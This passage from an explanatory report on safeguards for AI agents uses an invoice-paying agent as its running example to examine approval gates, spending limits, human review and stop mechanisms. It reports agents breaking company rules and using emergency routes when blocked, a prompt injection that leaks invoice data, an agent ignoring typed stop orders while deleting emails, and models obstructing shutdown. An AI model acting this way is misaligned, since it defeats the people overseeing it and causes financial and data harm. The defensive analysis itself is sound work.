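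*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example in which an approval rule fails because the workflow checks it only once. A manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The workflow checks the rule when the file shows $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000. Every step works correctly, but the customer gets an automatic quote despite $285,000 in past losses. For invoices, the harness must therefore check the amount that will leave the bank, including anything added after the approval.

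### When nobody answers

A held action needs a deadline and a fixed outcome if no one decides in time. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* allows three outcomes, none of which permits execution: refuse the action, pass it to someone with the authority to decide, or record it as unresolved. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises that, for cybersecurity work, the harness should "fail closed if review times out", meaning that it blocks the action.

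Automatic approval after a timeout would delay unchecked payments without stopping them. A faulty payment that arrives on Friday evening would go out over the weekend because nobody was there to check it. Refusal is nearly always the better default for the invoice agent, because a late payment usually costs less than a lost one. The company can reduce late payments by passing urgent invoices to a second approver before the deadline.

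How long an action should wait for approval depends on the task. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, documentation for the company's agent software, shows an expense claim that waits up to seven days. That limit would be reasonable for an invoice due in a month but useless for one due tomorrow. Agno's *Timeout* describes a setting that resolves expired requests according to a policy the developer chooses in advance, so someone in the company should know what that policy is.

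Refusing an action is not safe in every business process. If an agent proposes to shut off a leaking pipe, doing nothing may do more harm. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore calls for a "safe default" set by policy instead of one answer for all cases. Where waiting causes the damage, though, an approval gate is probably the wrong control.

### Why the rules belong in the harness

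A rule in the model's instructions is a much weaker control than one enforced by the harness. In recent experiments, agents often broke rules that no software enforced.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, the finance procedure required two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool showed that one was missing. The agents ran on 12 publicly downloadable models. When the rule was in a company document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when under pressure from the harness to finish the job. When the user stated the same rule in the task, they broke it in 4.7% of runs without that pressure and 8.5% with it.

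Ignorance of the rule explains almost none of these violations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. Violation rates under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model. In all the scenarios, the tools would carry out the forbidden action. Agents most often broke a rule by using an emergency option after the normal path was closed, so an approval requirement on the ordinary payment tool has to cover urgent and manual payments as well.

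*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to make it break company rules, including limits on amounts and requirements for two approvals. The model carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases when its instructions left out the rules. It did so in 13% to 15% when the rules were included, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the requests were deliberate provocations, these rates do not describe everyday work.

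Putting the rules in the instructions is therefore worthwhile, but it does not replace enforcement. Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to check each call before execution, which reduced the share of successful violations to about 8%. This kind of model is useful for rules that are hard to express in code, such as "refer unusual invoices". For a limit of 10,000 euros, a comparison in the harness is better because it gives the same result however persuasive the request is.

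Such checks can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small programs that check tool calls can do this by blocking errors that would otherwise spoil the data for later steps. In Sohail and Haider's trials, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks with its safeguards and 17 without them, partly because precise error messages helped the model correct itself.

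Zhou and colleagues describe harness settings at the user, project and organisation levels, with organisation-wide limits that a project cannot override. A payment threshold belongs at the organisation level, so that a team in a hurry cannot raise it.

### Limits that count sums

A limit on single actions is easy to get around, often unintentionally. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day without approval. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily one, which checking each purchase separately cannot detect. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, the founder of a security company describes a customer who asks for ten refunds of $50 because a single refund of $500 would go to a reviewer.

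The harness therefore has to keep running totals. *AESP* (2026), a proposed system for payments by agents, checks each payment against a per-payment limit and against rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. It also reserves the amount in the same step as the check. Otherwise, two payments of 800 euros arriving together could both pass with only 1,000 euros left in the budget.

A budget attached to an agent's credentials may not limit its total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a scheme for agents to pass authority to other agents, the token that carries the authority states a spending ceiling but does not track what the agent has already spent. The scheme leaves the software that runs the agent to add up the payments. Totals can also be wrong because, as Kurady and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the right sum for a customer or supplier who appears under several names or accounts.

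For the invoice company, a daily total would catch duplicate payments or a sudden surge in payments. It would miss the fault in the running example, because the agent sends the usual amount of money to the wrong recipients. A total for each recipient would work better if most of the misdirected payments went to one supplier, but not if they were spread over dozens.

### Approval gates in two current frameworks

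Developers rarely have to build an approval step from scratch. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes one for the company's widely used agent-building software. The developer lists the tools that need review and can add a condition, such as an amount above a threshold. When a tool call matches, the software saves the run and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call. For tools that ask the user a question, the person can also answer directly.

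Only calls that match the list wait for approval, so a payment tool that someone adds later and forgets to list will run without review, contrary to the rule that anything unforeseen goes to a person. The software also checks the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer applies, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject". For example, if the condition depends on a running daily total, a clerk could reject a payment, the total could reset at midnight, and the payment would go out when the run resumes. LangChain tells developers to make sure that the condition always gives the same result for the same call, so a changing total needs a separate check.

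OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar gate. A developer marks a tool as always needing approval or writes a function that decides for each call. When a call needs approval, the run returns a list of pending approvals and a saved state, then continues from that state after the decision. For long waits, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state, because the agent's instructions or tools may have changed by the time someone answers.

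An approval normally covers one call, but the developer can offer an option to approve future calls to the same tool automatically. If someone chooses that option once for a payment tool, later payments could go through without review. OpenAI warns that checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and advises developers to place checks next to the tool that carries out the action. A check next to the payment tool still applies when a sub-agent makes the payment.

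### What the invoice company leaves unreviewed

The 540 payments a day that don't wait for a person's approval are worth 540,000 euros. On the day of the fault, 54 of them, worth about 54,000 euros, go to the wrong accounts.

Whether a gate for new accounts catches a payment sent to the wrong supplier depends on how the rule defines "new". If it means an account the company has never paid, a payment that goes to another existing supplier by mistake passes. If it means an account that doesn't match the one on file for the intended supplier, the same payment waits for approval. The running example uses the first, looser rule. The stricter rule would have sent 54 more payments to the reviewers on the day of the fault, adding almost two hours of work, but it would not help if the supplier file were wrong.

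The company could also check a random 5% of the unreviewed payments after they are sent. This would mean checking 27 more payments a day, which would take another 54 minutes. If one payment in ten were misdirected, the sample would include at least one of them on about 95% of days, although the money would already be gone. If only one payment a day were misdirected, the sample would include it on 5% of days.

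## Making human review catch errors

At the invoice company, 60 payments a day wait for a clerk, who has about two minutes for each. Suppose the fault affects these payments too, and six of the 60 name the wrong account. The approval gate holds all six, but it prevents a loss only if the clerk notices the error. In experiments from 2026, people in a similar position caught from less than a tenth to about three quarters of the faults researchers had planted. The rate depended heavily on what the reviewers could see, and it probably also fell as they answered more requests.

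### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a clerk approves a payment because the agent's reason sounds plausible. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the system did not flag, as when a clerk does not check the account number because no warning appeared. The safety report also cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

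Attention also declines when people seldom have to step in. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect and that long use wears down the skills needed for supervision, though much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation.

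Approval fatigue has a different cause, the number of requests. People who must answer dozens or hundreds stop reading them closely. A reviewer who always clicks "approve" may not trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Sending fewer requests should relieve fatigue, but a clerk who almost never sees a faulty payment may stop looking for one, even if only a few payments arrive each day.

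### Experiments with planted faults

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

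Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so a low score for human reviewers helped its case. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and might have been more careful at work. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline.

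In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers fail. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

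Most of these failures happened even though participants did extra checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they misread it. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The clerk at the invoice company can fail in the same way by carefully comparing the amount with the invoice but never checking the account number.

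A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

People are especially bad at catching errors when an attacker has taken over the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with compromised agents on realistic tasks. In one task, choosing a job candidate, a hidden note in a CV could distort the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts sometimes did worse than other participants because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

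### How people approve and interrupt in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

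The settings that users choose are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not make clear what the command would do.

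Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, and watched it run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that Claude Code users rely less on approvals and interrupt more often as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next halt.

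Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to actively monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Neither reading shows that people interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and much of this is ordinary steering.

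People who watch a system in order to interrupt it must also be able to see the error and have time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which an error went unnoticed until it had done harm. In 114 of 152 incidents with less autonomous systems, the error was in an output that looked correct, while in 54 of 60 incidents with more autonomous systems, people had no chance to intervene or got it too late. A developer can interrupt a long editing session and restore the files, but a clerk who watches payments leave the bank has no time to stop them.

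### Green's objection and what later work has answered

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Perez also cites, is the best-known older case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can do this job. Green argued that such policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

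Green wrote mainly about systems that advise an official, such as risk scores. The 2026 experiments extend Green's central finding to agents that act, since their reviewers also missed many faults and often felt sure of themselves. But different information, and possibly feedback, can considerably change the share of faults that reviewers catch, so the claim that people cannot supervise machines is too broad.

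Green's demand for evidence still applies, and some designers have adopted it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other. A company would test when the review takes place, how many errors it catches and how it fails. Under this approach, the invoice company cannot count its clerk as a safeguard until it knows roughly what share of wrong account numbers the clerk catches.

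### Fewer requests

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates reviewers who become more likely to approve with every request and concludes that fewer requests help only if the ones that remain are those that matter. How quickly the simulated reviewers tire is an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how many requests are too many.

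For many agents, few requests matter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents take appear irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, and almost half came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The share of irreversible actions would be far higher for an agent that pays invoices.

A company can also have people approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists as a way to reduce fatigue. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code makes this attractive. But the agent may depart from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. At the invoice company, a person who approved the plan "pay today's approved invoices" would not see a wrong account number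 in one of the invoices.

Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a survey of 518 US executives for the automation company Zapier. Of these executives, 26% said that people at their company approve every AI action they feasibly can. Gillespie claims that these companies get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work, but provides no comparison. The survey found that 49% of executives whose companies had suffered harm from unreviewed AI thought there was too much oversight, compared with 9% of other executives. This may be partly because reviewers had too much to read, but companies that watch closely may also discover more problems.

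### Showing what an action will do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Even a technical reviewer may learn little from such a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Whoever approves the command also approves everything inside the script.

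*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) tests how much improving approval requests helps reviewers. In one scenario, which is close to the running example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the tool is permitted and the recipient is approved.

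In the experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
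| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect of the action and earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it around the effect added about eight percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of almost 20. Reviewers took about twice as long as with the short description, found the work more demanding, and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The new arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement.

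These volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half the requests contained a fault, so they had little time to tire and good reason to stay alert. A clerk who sees one wrong account number in a thousand payments would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, even with the best version of the request.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent had to work out the price of aquarium tickets. In six attempts it could not find a child's price and estimated one, and only half of the participants who reviewed those attempts noticed. The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements, marks whether the agent met them, and states its assumptions.

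In the final study, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Their average confidence when accepting a wrong answer was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this.

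The two experiments are compatible. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases but reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easier than doing the task alone. For a payment, an easily checked display would show the account number on file next to the one in the tool call and mark any digit that differs. A statement from the agent that it has verified the account would be worse than no statement if it reassured the clerk. Joshi therefore has the harness put its own reason for the request above the agent's description. *Let the Agent Do It?* also makes the sensible proposal of showing whether someone can reverse the action, though the idea comes from a study of how people decide, not a test of such a display.

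### Time, expertise and independent judgement

In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that a slower review finds more defects. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invoice company, these results favour a clerk who knows the suppliers over one who knows the software.

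Several remedies aim to make reviewers think before they agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that they record a reason whether they agree or disagree. It also advises companies to keep workloads manageable and audit a sample of approvals. The evidence is best for having reviewers judge first, which *Trusting the Tool* reports can reduce over-reliance. For example, a clerk could type in the account number from the invoice before seeing the agent's version. This takes longer, so it suits payments to new accounts better than all 60 payments.

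Mitchell and colleagues also suggest deliberate interruptions, rotation of reviewers, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying work. These measures come from long experience with other automated systems, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on agents. Rotation is of limited use in a small finance department, where the replacement may know the suppliers less well.

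### Seeded errors and second reviewers

A company can measure its reviewers by occasionally inserting a faulty request, such as a payment, and recording whether they catch it. The harness must block the inserted request even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment took a similar precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so no dangerous command could run.

Seeded errors may also improve performance. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more of the defects without checking more often. Practice may explain some of the rise, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

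Estimating the clerk's catch rate precisely takes many seeded errors. If the clerk catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The seeded errors must also resemble real ones. Catching a payment to an absurdly named supplier would show that the clerk is paying some attention, but not that the clerk compares account numbers.

Two reviewers often miss the same errors, because both see the same request and each may rely on the other to be careful. If each catches 40% of errors, together they would catch 64% if their misses were independent, but the overlap lowers that figure. None of the experiments described here tested pairs of reviewers. A second reviewer probably helps most when working from a different source, for instance by confirming a new account with the supplier while the first checks the invoice.

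### Automated checks before the human one

Software can also check an action before a person reviews it. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session. The check is a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

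The testers refused only six commands that the software check allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review therefore added almost nothing in this setting, where the danger was visible in the command itself.

The check did less well at catching actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions of this kind by Claude, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An attentive user would know that they had not agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

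Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

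An automated check can make human review worse if the clerk assumes that every payment it let through is safe, which would be an error of omission. To limit this, the company can have software compare the account number on every payment with the supplier file, and have the clerk handle cases where the file itself may be wrong, such as a supplier's request to change its account.

### Whether review shifts blame onto the reviewer

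Critics argue that human review often does little except supply someone to hold responsible. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe an "illusion of accountability" when a system only lists and summarises its steps. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving final approval does not by itself make a person meaningfully responsible, because that person may not understand the work well enough to judge it. For example, if a clerk approves a payment from a screen that does not show the account on file, the log still records the clerk as the approver.

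There is little direct evidence on how often companies blame their reviewers. In the survey that Gillespie reports, 38% of executives said their companies had suffered harm from AI work that nobody had reviewed, and 38% of this group said the company had disciplined an employee or team or held them accountable. Because these cases involved no review, they do not show how companies treat people who approve a faulty action.

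Defenders of review reply that people know things that cannot be built into a software check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve, because users change their minds during a task and judge results by personal standards. In their study, the three participants who noticed that ticket prices varied by day disagreed about how to handle this. Human supervision can also protect an agent from deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), as summarised by Hossain and colleagues, found that people who oversaw screen-operating agents were better at avoiding manipulative web pages, although the task narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

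Critics of human review are right about much of current practice, in which reviewers answer long series of uninformative requests and nobody measures what they miss. Its defenders have the better argument where the correct decision depends on knowledge outside the system. A clerk who phones a supplier about a changed account can discover a fraud that looks like a valid payment in every company record. If the company wants to hold the clerk responsible for such payments, it has to allow time for the call, which takes more than two minutes, provide a phone number that did not come from the invoice, and accept that some suppliers will be paid late.

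## Building a stop that takes effect

On the day of the fault, the invoice agent sends between five and six payments an hour to the wrong accounts. No clerk checks them first, so each hour between the company noticing the problem and a stop taking effect costs about 5,400 euros. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while in cases of informational or economic harm, mostly nobody had clear authority to stop the system. Two language models classified the incidents, so these proportions are rough.

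### Where a halt can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. The table below leaves out the last two, which few companies can use selectively, and adds the harness itself, credentials and the network.

| Where | What a halt achieves | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
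|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model proposes no further actions | Tool calls it has already issued | Model provider |
| The harness | No further tool call leaves the loop | Calls already handed to other software, and new runs | Deployer, or the vendor of a hosted agent |
| Tools and connectors | The agent loses one way to act | The agent may retry or find another route | Deployer |
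| Credentials | The agent cannot log in to a service again | Derived credentials, and work the service has already accepted | Deployer, through its login system |
| The network | The agent cannot reach outside systems | Local work, and jobs that outside systems already hold | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The harness's server | The program ends | A copy that starts elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
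| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The harness, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |

For an agent that pays invoices, the most important places to build a stop are the harness and the connection to the bank. The company usually controls the harness and can end the agent's loop with a single change there. The bank connection is further from the agent, but every payment has to pass through it, whichever agent, copy or queue it comes from. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the term "fence" for a block at such a point, where the receiving system rejects any action that depends on authority the company has withdrawn. A company that can build only one dependable stop for payments should probably put it at the bank connection.

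Removing a single tool is less reliable because, as Perez points out, the harness may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. If the company disables the ordinary payment tool but leaves the one for urgent payments, the agent may use that instead. Agents in the office-task experiments similarly used emergency options when the normal ones were blocked.

The deployer does not control a halt at the model, and such a halt tends to be imprecise. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Companies whose agents relied on the models lost access, whether or not those agents were faulty. A deployer can get a similar effect more precisely by having its harness stop calling the model.

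Cutting the power, seemingly the surest method, may destroy or corrupt the logs that the invoice company needs to find out which payments were misdirected. It also doesn't stop anything the agent has already started elsewhere.

### A typed "stop" is only a message

Telling an agent to stop is the most natural way to halt it, but it may not work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on an email inbox and had told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it by instant message to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue wrote afterwards, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and that she had to run to the computer instead.

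The extent of the damage is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete them. These accounts all seem to be based on Yue's own posts, and they agree that the typed orders did not work.

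A typed order to stop, like a rule in the agent's instructions, only influences what the model proposes next. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often such an order works. An agent began a harmless, read-only health check of a server. After its first or second command, it received an order to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation.

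With two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the agent stopped in none of 40 runs. It issued about two and a half more commands on average, essentially the rest of the health check. The models never mentioned the stop order when it came at the end of the output, and when it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but carried on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same test.

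These models are old, and the task was harmless, so there was little reason to heed a halt. Ignoring an order that appears in a command's output can also be correct, since attackers hide instructions there. The spread from 0% to 80% across models is more useful, because it shows that a company relying on typed orders could lose its ability to stop an agent by switching models, and would see no difference until someone needed to stop it.

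Munirathinam also tested a small program in the harness that ended the loop as soon as the order appeared. It halted 120 of 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the same task depended on the model's cooperation. This result is expected because the program does not rely on the model, and a stop needs that independence. Perez also summarises laboratory tests in which models obstructed their own shutdown despite instructions to allow it, but the situations were contrived and do not show how common this would be in ordinary use.

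An agent that obeys too readily is also dangerous. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. Software outside the agent should therefore check who is giving a stop order. Otherwise anyone who can email the invoice agent could try to halt the company's payments.

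### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

An agent is interruptible if people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its work at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. In a case study applying its agent framework to OpenClaw, IMDA recommends running kill switches on a separate control layer for this reason.

An agent can undo a stop in the course of its normal work, without trying to resist it. For example, the invoice agent may be assigned to keep payments moving and also have access to its own server's settings. If someone closes the bank connection to stop the agent, it may treat this as a technical fault and reopen the connection with a permitted command. The settings that enforce the stop should therefore belong to an account the agent cannot use, preferably on another machine.

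The people in charge must also be able to reach the stop from wherever they are. Yue had a working control, but it was on a computer in another place. If a payment agent runs in the evening, a stop that works only from the finance office is of little use to a manager at home.

Sending the agent a stop message can still be useful. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt orders lets an agent complete the minimal step needed to reach a safe state and then report what it has done. A company can send the order, wait a few seconds, and then have the harness end the run regardless of the model's reply. At 54 payments an hour, a ten-second wait would let through an average of 0.15 further payments, an acceptable number for a tidier halt, but even ten seconds may be too long if an attacker controls the agent.

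### When "cancelled" does not mean stopped

A stop placed in the harness can still fail, because the harness's own stop functions may be faulty. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including the LangChain and OpenAI software whose approval gates were described earlier. The tests used small fixed programs with no model, so any failure came from the framework.

In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one ordinary way of running a tool in which the action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This typically happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. Cancelling the run made the framework stop waiting for the tool, but the tool kept working. For the invoice agent, the screen would show "cancelled" and the payment would still go out a moment later. The harm is limited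 to the action in progress, so this fault matters more for a tool that pays a whole batch of invoices than for one that pays them one at a time.

Time limits had similar gaps, but the frameworks handled them differently. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had taken effect. OpenAI's software did not allow a time limit on a kind of tool that it cannot interrupt, so developers at least learned of the problem in advance. Khan takes such differences as evidence that developers can avoid these failures.

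Pausing for approval failed in all five frameworks that can hold an action before it happens, because the pause holds back only the action awaiting approval. Any other actions the model requested in the same step go ahead. Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval of a 30,000-euro payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the clerk is still reading the request, and rejecting the payment does not unsend it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangChain's software, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took place during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later steps did.

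How often this happens depends on the model and the task. With live models and tasks written to provoke the pattern, actions still went through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the fault did not appear because the models made their changes one at a time, so a company could operate for months without noticing it.

Khan's remedy is a small separate program, outside the framework, that every action must pass before it takes effect. This gate holds actions during a pause, refuses them after a rejection or cancellation, and recognises duplicates. In Khan's tests, it blocked every failure found in the earlier measurements and added about a millisecond to each change, but Khan designed both the gate and the tests. The protection holds only if no action can bypass the gate, so at the invoice company, one forgotten script with its own bank password would defeat it.

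### One stop order, step by step

Suppose someone with the necessary authority orders a stop for the invoice agent. The company's payment software collects the agent's payments and sends them to the bank every half hour. The next batch is almost due, so the queue holds about 27 payments, two or three of them to the wrong accounts. The agent has also started a sub-agent that compares supplier statements and can request payments itself. A schedule starts a new run every morning.

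1. End the run. The harness stops calling the model and refuses any tool call that arrives late. It saves the log and the state of the work, which the company will need for repairs.
2. Block new runs. Staff switch off the morning schedule, any rule that starts the agent when an invoice arrives, and any software that restarts it after a crash.
3. Revoke credentials. The company withdraws the agent's access to the payment software, the ledger and the email system, including access tokens that the login system has already issued.
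4. Cancel queued work. Someone holds the batch before it reaches the bank. Revoking the agent's access does not do this, because the payment software sends the batch under its own credentials.
5. Find the agents it started. The harness's log shows the sub-agent, and staff go through the same steps for it.

If a person works through this list by hand and each step takes five minutes, the batch leaves before anyone reaches step 4, and the company loses two or three payments it could have held. For this agent, it is better to block transmission to the bank first and then do the rest, or to have a script carry out all the steps at once. Holding the batch also delays about 24 correct payments, which someone can release after checking them.

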